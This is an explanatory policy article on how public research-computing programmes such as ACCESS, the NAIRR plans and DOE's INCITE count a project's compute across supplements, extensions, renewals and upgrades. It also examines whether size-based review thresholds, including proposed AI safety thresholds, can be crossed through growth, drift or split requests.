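# Counting a research project's compute across renewals, supplements and extensions

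## What is a research allocation, and what does its review check?

Governments pay for large shared computers so that academics can run work that needs far more computing power than a departmental server has. Much of that work is scientific simulation, and a growing part is training and testing AI models. Researchers rarely pay for time on these computers. Instead, they apply for a research allocation, which is a grant of computing time on a shared machine for a named project and a set period.

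Programmes review large applications more closely than small ones. A student trying out a machine may need only a paragraph and a staff member's approval, while a group seeking a large share of it writes a long proposal for a panel of experts. The scrutiny threshold is the amount of compute at which the fuller review begins. Some people who work on AI policy would also like to use such thresholds to pick out the AI projects on public machines that deserve a check for possible harm.

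Few projects get all their compute at once. A project can start small, then receive a top-up, more time, and a new grant the following year. Each step has its own request, with its own size, and the programme's rules determine whether anyone adds them together.

### From request to job

ACCESS, the programme that distributes time on research computers funded largely by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has a fairly typical process. The principal investigator (PI), who leads the project, submits a request describing the work and the resources it needs. Under ACCESS policies, the PI is then responsible for the project, and the programme expects the PI to know how collaborators are using the allocation and how much of it the project has used overall. The PI can add students and colleagues, including colleagues abroad, and their work draws on the same balance.

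If reviewers approve the request, the programme makes an award. ACCESS makes most of its awards in credits, a kind of internal currency. The PI then chooses a machine and exchanges credits for time on it, as ACCESS's guide *Use credits* describes. The machine's operator can approve, change or decline the exchange. The largest projects receive time on particular machines directly instead of credits.

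Researchers then use the allocation by running jobs. A job is a program that a researcher places in the machine's queue, specifying how many processors it needs and for how long. After the job runs, accounting software subtracts the compute it used from the project's balance. For AI work the common unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor in use for one hour, so a training run that occupies 64 processors for 50 hours uses 3,200 GPU-hours.

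People easily confuse awarded compute with consumed compute. Awarded compute is the amount the programme has granted, which is known on the day of the decision. Consumed compute is the amount the project's jobs have used, which can be found only in the machine's records and usually builds up over months. The award is a ceiling, and many projects never reach it.

### Supplement, extension, renewal, upgrade

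An allocation can change after the first award. Suppose a programme has two size classes, small allocations of up to 10,000 GPU-hours and medium ones of up to 40,000. A linguist wants to train speech-recognition models for languages with few recordings. In January she requests 6,000 GPU-hours over twelve months and receives them.

By August her group has used 5,000 GPU-hours, and the models still make too many errors. She requests a supplement, which is extra compute during the current allocation period. The programme grants 4,000 more GPU-hours and leaves her end date unchanged.

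In December, the period is about to end with 2,000 GPU-hours unused because a postdoc left in the autumn. ACCESS projects forfeit whatever remains when a period ends, and suppose this programme has the same rule. The linguist asks for an extension to the end of March. An extension only gives her more time to use the compute she already has. Jetstream2, a research cloud where ACCESS projects can use their credits, tells its users that "Extensions only add time."

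In April, after her project has used its first 10,000 GPU-hours, she obtains a renewal, which is a new allocation that continues an existing project after its period ends. Hers provides another 10,000 GPU-hours over twelve months. The project is now fifteen months old, but its balance looks like a new project's.

By November she has used that as well, and her models have become good enough that she wants to train a much larger one. She applies for an upgrade, which moves a running project to a larger size class, and asks for 25,000 GPU-hours on top of the 10,000 in her current allocation.

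| Step | Compute requested | Awarded to date, if approved | Consumed before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request (January) | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Supplement (August) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Extension (December) | 0 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Renewal (April) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Upgrade (November) | 25,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 |

The extension is the easiest step to overlook. An official who adds up awards would record no change between December and April, although the project used 2,000 GPU-hours in those months.

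Nothing in this history suggests bad faith or bad planning. The NAIRR Task Force (2023), the expert group that designed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give US researchers compute and data, wanted the rules to allow supplements, advances and transfers because AI workloads are "extremely difficult to estimate in advance". Few researchers could state at the start how much compute a project would need in total. NSF has run a NAIRR pilot since January 2024 with more than 800 projects, and on 1 September 2026 it announced a permanent operations centre, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

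### Merit and harm

In a merit and efficiency review of a compute request, the reviewer assesses whether the work deserves scarce machine time and will use it well. In a safety or misuse review, the reviewer assesses whether the work, or the person behind it, could cause harm. A project could pass either review and fail the other. For example, a well-planned, efficient project might produce an effective tool for fraud.

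ACCESS reviewers consider whether the methods suit the research objectives, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient to answer the research questions, whether the project will use the chosen machines efficiently, and whether the request fits the grants that support the work. They do not judge the science again if a funder has already done so. The same four criteria apply to every request, "with the level of scrutiny rising with the scale of the requested resources". According to ACCESS's *Project Types*, the smallest class of project requires only a short overview, while the largest requires a proposal of up to ten pages and review by a merit panel.

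All four criteria concern the quality of the research and the sensible use of machines, and none concerns harm. Linking review to a project's size also makes sense for these purposes, since a badly planned large project takes machine time from many other groups, while a badly planned small one wastes too little to justify a panel meeting. The panel suits the same purposes because its members are volunteers with expertise in some area of computational science or engineering, who can recommend a smaller award or a different machine. They are probably not the right group to judge how someone might misuse a language model.

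ACCESS does have a check that serves the second purpose, but it applies to people. PIs and users must belong to a known organisation, use an email address from that organisation, and have no association with state sponsors of terrorism or with entities on several US government restriction lists. ACCESS tightened these rules after a July 2025 NSF notice. The rules apply equally to all projects, regardless of the amount of compute.

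The plans for the NAIRR separate the two purposes in much the same way. The task force proposed that staff review startup requests, worth roughly $1,000 of computing, within two weeks, and that quarterly panels review larger ones. The bar would rise "as the size of the request grows larger". Separately, the task force asked the body that would run the resource to write criteria for judging proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with help from an ethics board. It did not tie those criteria to size. An early call from the NAIRR Pilot listed six criteria for proposals, none of them about harm: fit with the theme of the call, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience and the estimated requirements.

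The size-based review in today's programmes is merit review, designed to share out scarce machines sensibly. Passing the toughest panel shows that a project is good science and will not waste the hardware, but the project may have had no safety check.

An earlier proposal did tie a question about harm to the size of a request. In *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford blueprint for what became the NAIRR, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) recommended a base level of compute that would meet most researchers' needs without individual review. Anyone who wanted more compute, or restricted data, would add an ethics impact statement to the application. Everyone else would be subject to a complaints process through which they could lose access.

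They chose that threshold mostly for administrative reasons. Reviewers would already be reading the larger applications, so one more document would add little work, while reviewing every project would be onerous and would often happen before there was much to examine. They also worried about a government body judging academic research by vague ethical standards. None of these reasons depends on projects with more compute being more dangerous.

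Ho and colleagues also noted that research changes after approval, which matters more for a project that lasts for years. Many of the decisions with ethical consequences come later, and a reviewer who sees only the initial proposal cannot weigh them. The linguist's first application described small models for languages with few recordings, but by the second November she wants to build something else.

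### The 2022 proposal for tiered access

In 2022, the NAIRR task force invited comments on its interim report. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, responded with *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). They argued that the draft protected sensitive data well enough but did too little about the risks of AI systems that researchers might build with the resource. They proposed basing the level of safety review on compute, with tiers of access in which safety duties would grow with the amount of compute.

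Researchers with small amounts of compute would face few or no duties. They might describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR staff would spot-check whether the compute was going to the stated purpose. A project at the high end would undergo an extended review and follow policies on how it could publish and use its model. It might also have to follow the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST was then drafting. NAIRR could require external audits or red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, to find risks that the developers had missed. Heim and Anderljung also suggested early access for a few dozen researchers, with a bounty for anyone who found a flaw. Some of the most capable models might then reach the public only through an interface with monitoring and filters.

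They argue for measuring compute because the performance of machine-learning models tends to rise with the compute used to train them. The leading systems of the day had all used a great deal. Google's language model PaLM, for example, took more than 64 days to train on thousands of chips, at an estimated cost of $9 million to $23 million. Performance is in turn a guide to potential impact, both good and bad, because people can put a more capable system to more uses. Data also affects performance, but the field had no agreed measure of data quality to base a rule on.

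Heim and Anderljung thought it insufficient to judge a model by its intended use, the obvious alternative to compute, because a system built for one use can often serve another. For example, someone could repurpose an AI tool for drug discovery to design toxic substances. Even developers struggle to predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do, let alone how people will use it. Heim and Anderljung did not want compute to be the only test, and allowed for stricter requirements in high-risk fields such as health care and biometric identification.

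Heim and Anderljung suggested, as a starting point, setting the thresholds at a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of a state-of-the-art system, probably measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. The threshold would be *T* = *f* × *C*, where *C* is the compute of the leading run and *f* is a fraction they left for others to choose. *C* is convenient because developers often publish it and researchers track it, but it changes over time. Heim and Anderljung reported that the compute behind leading models had been doubling roughly every six months, and at that pace a threshold that kept up with *C* would quadruple in a year. They also expected thresholds to differ by field, since the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models.

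*C* covers one training run, but an allocation covers the whole development process, including failed runs, small experiments and evaluations. They partly acknowledged this mismatch, noting that *C* leaves out the rest of development. A project could therefore use *T* in total without any single training run reaching it, or spread one large training run over two allocations.

Heim and Anderljung do not say what a programme would measure against *T*. They write of "projects receiving small amounts of compute" and of greater care "the more compute a project is allocated", which could mean a running total, since a project may receive several awards. But they also describe the tiers as conditions of access, which a programme grants when a request arrives, so *T* could instead apply to each request. Their submission contains no rule for supplements or renewals, and its spot checks concern the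 purpose of the work and do not mention its accumulated size.

Five weeks later, Heim and Anderljung's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) made the same recommendation to the British government in nearly the same words, again without a counting rule. After the British review was published, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* put tiered access first among its four suggestions. The omission is understandable, since these were short replies to public consultations, and authors leave details such as how to count a renewal to whoever runs the programme.

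However, the detail can determine whether a review happens. Suppose the linguist's programme had adopted tiered access with a threshold of 30,000 GPU-hours. Her upgrade request is for 25,000, and her project has already used 20,000. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but their sum, 45,000, exceeds it. The programme therefore needs to decide which of these numbers to compare with the threshold.

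## How can a project pass a threshold without a review at its full size?

The programme's rule for starting a fuller review determines whether it considers the linguist's new request, her project's past use or the sum of the two. The same project can trigger a fuller review under one rule but not under another.

### Requests, consumption and projected totals

Suppose a project makes *n* requests over its life, of sizes *r*₁ to *r*ₙ in GPU-hours. *T* is still the threshold, but *C* now stands for the compute the project has used so far, not the compute of a leading training run.

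| Rule | A fuller review starts when | When this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Request-based trigger | a single request *r* ≥ *T* | On the day of a request |
| Projected-total trigger | *C* + *r* ≥ *T*, where *r* is the new request | On the day of a request |
| Cumulative trigger | *C* ≥ *T* | At any time while jobs run |

A request-based trigger puts no limit on a project's total compute. If the threshold is *T* GPU-hours and every request is one GPU-hour below it, *n* requests add up to *n* × (*T* − 1). With a threshold of 100,000 GPU-hours, five requests of 99,999 come to 499,995, and none of them triggers a fuller review.

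The projected-total trigger fires whenever the request-based trigger does, because *C* + *r* is never smaller than *r*. It also fires on smaller requests from projects that have already used a lot of compute. A cumulative trigger counts only the compute a project has used, so a project that receives 150,000 GPU-hours and uses only 20,000 never reaches a threshold of 100,000.

The projected total leaves out any balance the project still holds. Suppose a PI receives 60,000 GPU-hours, uses 5,000, and then asks for 60,000 more. The projected total is 65,000, well below the threshold, but with the unspent 55,000 the project could use 120,000 in all. A programme could avoid this by adding the unspent balance to the projected total. If it does not, only a cumulative trigger would prompt a review before the project's next request.

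### An invented project of 180,000 GPU-hours

In this invented example, the threshold is 100,000 GPU-hours. A project receives 60,000 GPU-hours in its first year, then a supplement of 30,000. For the second year, it receives a renewal of 60,000, then another supplement of 30,000. The programme approves every request in full, and the group uses all its GPU-hours before asking for more.

| Step | Requested (*r*) | Consumed before the request (*C*) | Projected total (*C* + *r*) |
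|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Supplement | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Renewal | 60,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| Second supplement | 30,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 |

The request-based trigger never fires, since no request exceeds 60,000. The projected-total trigger fires at the renewal request, when the sum reaches 150,000. The cumulative trigger fires only once the group has used 10,000 of the renewal's hours. By then the group has its award and probably has jobs in the queue. At the renewal request, the programme could still have withheld the compute until someone had reviewed the project.

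Now suppose the group uses only half of its first-year compute and forfeits the rest. It has consumed 45,000 hours when it requests the renewal, so the projected total is 105,000 and the projected-total trigger still fires. The cumulative trigger fires only once the group has used 55,000 of the renewal's 60,000 hours. If the group also leaves half of its second-year compute unused, it ends with 90,000 hours consumed and the cumulative trigger never fires. The projected-total trigger would then have started a review of a project that stayed below the threshold.

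All of this assumes the programme carries the first year's consumption into the second. If a renewal reset the count, each year's total would be at most 90,000 GPU-hours and none of the triggers would fire.

### Where the extra compute comes from

Supplements tend to get a light review because someone has already approved the project. Jetstream2 asks for a progress report of "a paragraph or two" and typically reviews a supplement request within one or two business days. That seems proportionate for a modest supplement, but the earlier approval was for a smaller project.

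A renewal form gives only the amount of compute requested for the coming period. A group can therefore run at a steady rate for years, staying below the threshold in each period while its total use goes far above it. According to Jetstream2's user guidance, the ACCESS rules that apply to the machine allow projects in every class but the largest to renew without going through the allocation committee.

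An upgrade is the step most likely to prompt a closer look, since the PI is openly asking for a larger class. But whether it triggers a review can depend on which figure the form requires. If the linguist has to enter the additional amount, her 25,000 GPU-hours are below the threshold of 30,000. If she has to enter the new ceiling, which includes the 10,000 in her current allocation, the figure is 35,000 and sets off the request-based trigger. Neither figure includes the 10,000 hours from her first allocation.

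A group can also run parallel projects, each with its own balance, often because it has several research grants and wants to keep the work for each one separate. XSEDE, the NSF-funded programme that preceded ACCESS, allowed a PI only one allocation of each type, and ACCESS dropped that limit. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, found that the number of allocations per PI then began to rise. ACCESS (2024) reported 91 proposals from 58 PIs in a single round for its largest class. These figures show that parallel projects are common, but they don't show that anyone used them to avoid review, because proposals in that class go to a panel. But if the programme applied the triggers to each project separately, none of them would catch a group that spread its work this way.

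Finally, a project can use more than its award, because some machine operators let jobs continue after the balance runs out. The PI makes no request, so only a cumulative trigger can prompt a review. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018), which uses data on US machines, reports an extreme case. One project had an award of 3 million core-hours (one processor core for one hour) on the Open Science Grid, which pools computers at many institutions. It overcharged its account by more than 2,000 percent, which implies over 60 million core-hours beyond the award. Simakov and colleagues thought the operator's policies had probably allowed it.

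For an extension, *r* is zero in the formulas above, but the extension can postpone the next review because the group keeps using its leftover hours and the PI does not yet need a renewal. The largest ACCESS projects normally return to the panel every year, and a six-month extension, the longest ACCESS allows them, can stretch that interval to eighteen months. A programme could still check *C* against the threshold when a PI requests an extension.

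An extension can also let a project get a supplement when it would otherwise have needed a renewal. In the last 30 days of an allocation, the option to request a supplement disappears from the online form. Jetstream2 advises users who have reached this point to get a three-month extension first, after which the option should return.

### Growth, drift and splitting

The invented project's four requests could have had different causes. In ordinary growth, a pilot succeeds, or a method that works on a small dataset works better on a large one, and the PI asks for more compute because the results justify it.

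Drift of purpose is a change in what the compute is for. The linguist's group might move from recognising speech to generating it, and then to imitating particular speakers. Each step could follow naturally from the last, yet the final project would be very different from the one reviewers approved. Drift and growth can each happen without the other.

In deliberate splitting, the PI plans a large project from the start and divides the request so that each part stays under the threshold. The PI may only want a faster review. Under *National Service Projects*, the rules of Ireland's national supercomputing centre (ICHEC), review takes at most a week for the smallest class of project and up to twelve weeks for the largest. The rules forbid experienced users to keep applying for concurrent small projects "in order to avoid the stricter review process". Bank customers sometimes split a large transaction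 in a similar way to stay under a reporting limit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) models its scheme on a separate bank safeguard, *Know Your Customer* checks.

Growth is probably the most common way, if only because programmes recommend it. ACCESS tells researchers who are unsure of their needs to start with the smallest class and upgrade as they learn more. It even suggests that those who know they will need the largest class start with a smaller project while they wait for the next panel. ICHEC expects many users to get preliminary results from a small project and then apply for a bigger one. In Germany, TU Darmstadt says that small projects on its cluster may lead to larger ones, and that most research takes longer than a year, the maximum length of a project there. A researcher who follows this advice will make several separate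 requests without intending to avoid review.

Splitting a project also takes effort, since the PI has to write several requests, and staff can refuse any of them partway through the work. When splitting only avoids a merit panel, the main benefit is saved time. Groups would have a stronger incentive to split if crossing the threshold led to a safety review that could restrict what they publish, so a safety threshold may lead to more splitting than merit review has.

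### How often do projects grow past a threshold?

There is little direct evidence on this. ICHEC's ban on splitting suggests that its staff saw it as a real possibility, but the ban doesn't show how often people do it. The usage studies have better numbers, but they address slightly different questions.

Simakov and colleagues examined 13,226 US allocations from July 2011 to December 2016, including renewals and supplements and counting each combination of a project and a machine separately. Researchers never used 4,688 of them. Startup allocations, which are small awards for getting started, had a median size of 50,000 core-hours, and 28 percent went entirely unused. Researchers used at least part of every allocation in the largest 1 percent, and 97 percent of that group's total compute. Evidently many small projects never become large ones. The unused awards also show that adding up a project's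 awards can greatly overstate the compute it has used, especially if the project is small.

Growth is clearer for the system as a whole. White and colleagues found that the average GPU job on these US machines roughly tripled in size between 2014 and 2023. They also found that GPU jobs using Python were getting larger, which they attributed to AI software, although their data on those jobs came from only one machine. Jobs running two popular molecular dynamics programs hardly grew. As of June 2026, ACCESS reported that AI-related project activity had increased 900 percent since September 2022. These trends make AI projects more likely to reach a given threshold, but they could come from new, larger projects rather than growth in existing ones, so they don't show how many of them reach it through a series of smaller requests.

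Neither Simakov and colleagues nor White and colleagues set out to count such projects, but the records needed to do so are public. Towns (2023), in *XSEDE*, released data on US awards from 2004 to August 2022, with the dates, lead researcher, abstract and usage for each project. An analyst could convert the usage to a common unit, since an hour on one machine is not equivalent to an hour on another, then add up each project's usage and find the projects that crossed a chosen threshold without any single award of that size. Some of these projects may still have had a full review, because a large request can result in a smaller award.

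Such a count would show how often the gap occurred, at least before ACCESS took over, but not why. Abstracts might reveal some cases of drift, but probably not splitting, since a PI who divided a large plan to avoid review would be unlikely to say so.

### Why the gap matters whatever the cause

Ordinary growth can need further review even when nobody has done anything wrong, because the same inefficiency wastes more compute in a larger project. If the invented project's program wasted a fifth of its machine time, it would waste 12,000 GPU-hours of the first award, which a reviewer might reasonably let pass. Over the full 180,000 GPU-hours it would waste 36,000, and no one would have assessed the project at that size.

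The case for another review is arguably stronger for safety, given Heim and Anderljung's point about compute and capability. Pilots usually get more compute only if they work, so the projects that grow past a threshold are disproportionately those whose methods succeed. That success is another reason to review a project again if its method could be misused.

A project can drift until its original approval no longer fits the work. ACCESS requires PIs renewing its largest projects to describe any departures from the plan, which gives merit reviewers some chance of noticing drift. A review triggered by size only partly addresses the problem, because a project's work can become harmful while its compute use stays low.

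Splitting is the clearest example of the weakness in a request-based trigger, because the PI chooses the size of every request. The PI has less control over consumption, since a large piece of work needs its GPU-hours however the requests are divided. Counting those hours within one project would catch splitting as readily as growth, and the programme could start a review without first proving intent. The reviewer could then ask the PI why one plan had become four requests, and in many cases the PI would answer that nobody expected the pilot to work so well.

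## How does the US ACCESS programme count compute over a project's life?

ACCESS adds up a project's compute for as long as the same funding award, such as an NSF research grant, pays for the work. Supplements and upgrades count towards one limit, and an extension leaves that limit unchanged. When the award ends and the PI renews the project under a new award, the count restarts from zero. A PI with several funding awards can run a separate project for each, and each project has its own limit.

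### Four classes of project

Three of the four ACCESS classes have a limit in credits, and the PI's paperwork grows with the limit.

| Class | Limit | What the PI submits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | A summary of the planned work | ACCESS confirms that the PI is eligible and the machines are suitable |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | A one-page description | The same check as for Explore |
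| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | A three-page description | Members of the review committee judge its merit, at any time of year |
| Maximize | None | Up to ten pages, plus up to five on how well the software runs | The full committee discusses it at one of two meetings a year |

According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, a credit is worth about one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more credits. The rate varies between machines because each machine's operator sets its own, as Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023) explain in *ACCESS*, a short paper by leaders of the programme. They also planned a pilot in which operators could change their rates with demand or temporarily lower them.

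A limit in credits is therefore only a rough limit on compute. If an operator charged 60 credits for a GPU-hour, an Accelerate project could exchange its 3 million credits for 50,000 GPU-hours. If the operator halved the rate to 30 credits, the project would get 100,000 GPU-hours for the same 3 million credits. If a project used many of its credits for storage, its credit total would overstate its computing.

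ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* also shows that reviewers learn little about a small project's compute. Explore applicants don't have to estimate it, and Discover applicants describe the kinds of processors, storage and software they need. Accelerate applicants must estimate their core-hours or GPU-hours and break the total down by computation. For an AI project, that breakdown could show a reviewer whether the hours would go to one large training run or hundreds of small ones.

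ACCESS typically decides on requests in the three smaller classes within two weeks, but Maximize requests take longer. The next Maximize window opens on 15 December 2026, the committee meets on 8 March 2027, and awards start on 1 April. A PI who applied on the first day would wait three and a half months for machine time, which is a good reason to stay in a smaller class if the work will fit.

These credit limits were current in mid-June 2026. According to ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026), the notes of an executive council meeting, the allocations team hoped to introduce a new framework for international users by the end of July. The council also discussed an NSF prohibition on collaborating with certain parties, due on 1 October. It expected the prohibition mostly to refine checks that ACCESS already makes. Both changes appear to affect who may use the machines rather than how ACCESS counts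 their use.

### What counts towards the limit

In the three smaller classes, the credit limit covers the project's whole duration. If a funding award pays for the work, the project can last as long as the award does. A PI with a four-year NSF grant and a Discover project has 1.5 million credits in total for the four years.

ACCESS releases only half of a project's credit limit at first. To get the rest, the PI requests a supplement and attaches a progress report of up to three pages. The report covers what the group has done, how it used the machines and how it will finish the work. An Accelerate project can therefore receive at most 1.5 million credits before the PI has to submit a progress report. The PI can request this supplement only once, and a group that needs more has to apply for a larger class.

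This is a modest form of cumulative review. It happens when the project's total reaches a certain point, however many months that takes, and the reviewer has some evidence of how the work has gone. But the report is short and is meant to show progress, so a group whose work had changed direction might not mention the change.

ACCESS also applies the Accelerate limit of 3 million credits to each funding award as a whole, even if the PI starts in Explore and moves up through the classes. Anyone who needs more for the same award must eventually write a Maximize proposal, so a PI should not be able to avoid the larger review by opening a second Accelerate project for the same grant. The PI also cannot pool balances, because ACCESS does not allow credits to move between projects.

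When a project moves to a larger class, which ACCESS calls an "opportunity", ACCESS subtracts the credits the project has already used. The first instalment in the new class is "half of the total amount for the new opportunity minus the amount consumed" in the smaller one. This could mean either *L*/2 − *U* or (*L* − *U*)/2, where *L* is the new limit and *U* is the amount used.

| Upgrade, with the smaller class fully used | Halve first: *L*/2 − *U* | Subtract first: (*L* − *U*)/2 |
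|---|---|---|
| Explore to Discover | 750,000 − 400,000 = 350,000 | 1,100,000 ÷ 2 = 550,000 |
| Discover to Accelerate | 1,500,000 − 1,500,000 = 0 | 1,500,000 ÷ 2 = 750,000 |

Subtracting first is probably the better reading. Halving first would leave a PI who had used a whole Discover allocation and won an upgrade with no credits at the start of the new class (bottom row), which surely nobody intended. In its favour, halving first would give the former Explore project 750,000 credits in all, the same as a project that began in Discover would have at the same stage.

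PIs would avoid the zero by upgrading earlier. According to ACCESS, a PI who expects to need more than the current class allows can attach the progress report to an upgrade request. A Discover project that did this after using its first 750,000 credits would begin Accelerate with 750,000 more if ACCESS halved before subtracting, or 1,125,000 more if it subtracted before halving. However, the policies describe upgrades as a step for PIs who have exhausted the smaller class.

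This ambiguity hardly affects the lifetime total. Under either reading, the former Explore project ends up with 1.5 million credits, including the 400,000 it has already used, if it later receives the rest of the Discover limit. The readings differ only in how much the project can use before its next progress report.

A project that upgrades may be able to slightly exceed the limit of its new class. Jetstream2 advises users to exchange all their credits, then request an upgrade once they have used about 90 percent of the resulting machine time. An Explore project that did this would have used the equivalent of 360,000 credits and still hold 40,000. If ACCESS subtracted only the used part and let the project keep the balance, the group could use 1.54 million credits in a class with a limit of 1.5 million. The excess is too small to worry about, and Jetstream2 says the upgraded project keeps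 its allocation number, which should make its earlier use easy to find.

Extensions don't reset the count either. If the funder moves the end date of an award, the PI can extend the ACCESS project to match, and can add up to six months after the award ends to finish the work. If the project still has a lot of compute left when the PI requests an extension, ACCESS lets a machine's operator cut the project's balance.

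ACCESS counts compute most strictly for projects without a merit-reviewed funding award. It approves them for twelve months and allows yearly extensions up to five years in total, but only while their total use stays within the limit of their class. An unfunded Accelerate project that lasted all five years would average at most 600,000 credits a year. The PI also has to combine all their unfunded research into one project.

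### When the count starts again

When a funded project's award ends, the PI may renew the project under a subsequent award, and ACCESS then gives it the full credit limit again. According to ACCESS's *How-To*, the option to renew appears in the online system during the last 30 days, and the PI chooses which class to renew into.

A group that develops one family of AI models under three successive grants, and renews its Accelerate project with each new grant, could receive 9 million credits. That is three times the amount at which a project under a single grant would have to go to the Maximize panel. If ACCESS releases each renewal in halves, as it does a first award, the group would make six requests of 1.5 million credits each.

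| Step | Awarded to date | What the PI provides |
|---|---|---|
| First request, first grant | 1,500,000 | Three-page description |
| Supplement | 3,000,000 | Progress report |
| Renewal, second grant | 4,500,000 | New Accelerate request |
| Supplement | 6,000,000 | Progress report |
| Renewal, third grant | 7,500,000 | New Accelerate request |
| Supplement | 9,000,000 | Progress report |

This group does get some review. Members of the committee read its first description, ACCESS decides on each supplement, and the operators can turn down its credit exchanges. But the full committee never meets to discuss the project, the group never has to show how efficiently its software runs at scale, and none of these steps requires anyone to consider the 9 million credits together.

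Sources disagree about how Accelerate renewals are reviewed. ACCESS lists merit review by a panel for Accelerate projects and has PIs complete a request form when they renew, but Jetstream2's user advice is that these renewals skip the committee. This probably means that they skip the committee's twice-yearly meetings, and in that case committee members would still read them. If the advice is literally true, the group's second and third allotments of 3 million credits would get even less scrutiny than the first.

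Jetstream2 also recommends renewals over extensions for anyone who wants to continue for another year, partly because renewing has become so simple. This advice steers users towards the option that can reset a project's compute count, which an extension would keep running. For the smaller classes, ACCESS's own policies describe renewal more narrowly, as a move to a new funding award.

ACCESS generally allows one project for each merit-reviewed grant, so a PI with three grants could hold three Accelerate projects at once and receive the same 9 million credits in a third of the time it would take to hold them one after another. The PI may instead combine related grants in one project, but would then have a single limit. Closely collaborating researchers are supposed to submit one joint request, which stops them from each getting a separate limit for the same work, though ACCESS makes exceptions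 for classes, training and online services that a PI runs for other scientists. These rules don't settle whose compute a programme should add together.

Restarting the compute count with each award is reasonable for merit review, because a funder has approved new science and ACCESS expects the compute to be in proportion to the funding. It is less reasonable for a safety check, because the group in the example might carry the same model, code and data from one grant to the next. The third grant would then build on everything the first two had funded.

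A change of programme can also reset the count. When ACCESS replaced XSEDE, it placed existing projects in the class that roughly matched their current allocations. Once those allocations ran out, PIs could close the old project and start a new one under the new rules, with no deduction for what they had used under XSEDE. A similar reset could happen again. ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026), the agenda for a February meeting of machine operators, included the question of what would happen if the project ended without a successor. By July, ACCESS teams were drafting plans for a sixth year.

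### Maximize projects

Maximize, by contrast, has no upper limit, although operators may set limits for their own machines. The PI goes back to the committee each year, so a large project gets a full review regularly, whatever its total.

Reviewers see some of a project's past usage when it applies for renewal. The group must submit a progress report of up to three pages on how it used its last allocation, and the scoring sheet has an entry for prior usage, according to ACCESS. If the group left a lot of compute unused, it has to explain why, and reviewers may give it less next time. The PI must also describe what other computers the group can use, or risk rejection.

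The panel uses all of this to decide about the coming year. It doesn't have to consider whether six years of approved requests together warrant a different kind of review. An experienced reviewer might notice that they do, but committee members serve for about three years, with one possible renewal, so a long project can continue after the people who approved it have left the committee.

A Maximize project can request a supplement of any size during the year, though an operator may grant less if its machine is busy. The PI must justify the extra compute under the usual review criteria. When demand is high, ACCESS may refuse the request or hold it for the next committee meeting, which implies that at other times it can decide without one. A project could therefore grow a good deal between two annual reviews, and the committee would find out at the next renewal, after the group had used the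 compute.

ACCESS also allows a Maximize project to renew outside the twice-yearly windows as one of the smaller classes. The policies have a formula for subtracting past use when a project moves to a larger class, but none for when it moves to a smaller one. Maximize awards are in units of time on particular machines, so a total of credits doesn't include them unless someone converts them.

### Why small requests get a light review

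The leaders of ACCESS wanted more people to use the machines. Boerner and colleagues describe a service that should be open to researchers from institutions of any size, working at any scale, with several points of entry for different needs. They thought credits would help because a newcomer could try several machines before settling on one. ACCESS also allowed graduate students to lead Explore and Discover projects, normally with a supporting letter from an adviser.

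In slides from the programme's first year, ACCESS (2022) gave one of its objectives as to "align the proposal-writing effort with level of resource need". A ten-page proposal makes little sense for a student who wants to test some code, and a committee that had to read hundreds of them would have less time for projects large enough to use a whole machine. ACCESS also mentioned "real and perceived barriers", presumably because some researchers never apply if they expect the process to be difficult.

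Because anyone eligible can get a small project with little effort, ACCESS says it will enforce the limit of each class to be fair to everyone else. Its allocations team says it acts as a gatekeeper when necessary to balance demand with supply. The lifetime count thus began as a way to share a scarce resource, and it does that fairly well.

Few figures show how the system works in practice. ACCESS publishes its typical decision times, but apparently no counts of supplements, renewals and upgrades by class. *From Vision to Evaluation*, by Hart, Deems and Herriott, explains how the allocations service measures its performance. Several of the main indicators combine sets of other measures. Such indicators could show that the service was meeting its goals without showing how many projects had passed 3 million credits through renewals.

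An outside analyst could begin to estimate that number, because ACCESS publishes approved awards with each project's title, abstract and PI. Requests, supporting documents and reviewers' comments stay confidential unless the PI agrees to release them. The analyst could therefore find a project that had received 9 million credits over three grants, but would need help from ACCESS or the PI to learn whether any reviewer had noticed the total.

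## How do other public programmes treat top-ups, renewals and overuse?

Most other public programmes give a project a fresh balance each year, regardless of how much it used before. Several also let a project keep running jobs after it has used its whole award. Reviewers treat past use mainly as evidence that a team can use a machine well, so heavy use tends to help a project get more compute.

### Renewals and caps at the US Department of Energy

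The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds some of the largest computers open to academics, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Two programmes allocate most of the time on them. INCITE allocates up to 60 percent of the hours to very large projects in any field, and ALCC allocates about 30 percent, favouring science related to DOE's mission. Both measure time in node-hours. A node is a section of the machine, and each node on Frontier or Aurora contains several GPUs, so one node-hour equals several GPU-hours.

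PIs can ask INCITE for one, two or three years of compute. INCITE (2024) requires those with multi-year awards to apply for renewal each year. A panel of outside scientists then checks whether the project has met its milestones and whether next year's plans still fit the original goals. INCITE has turned down some renewals, often because the scope had changed so much that the work no longer met INCITE's criteria, or because the team had made too little progress.

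This is a stronger check on drift of purpose than ACCESS's short progress report, although it is still a merit review.

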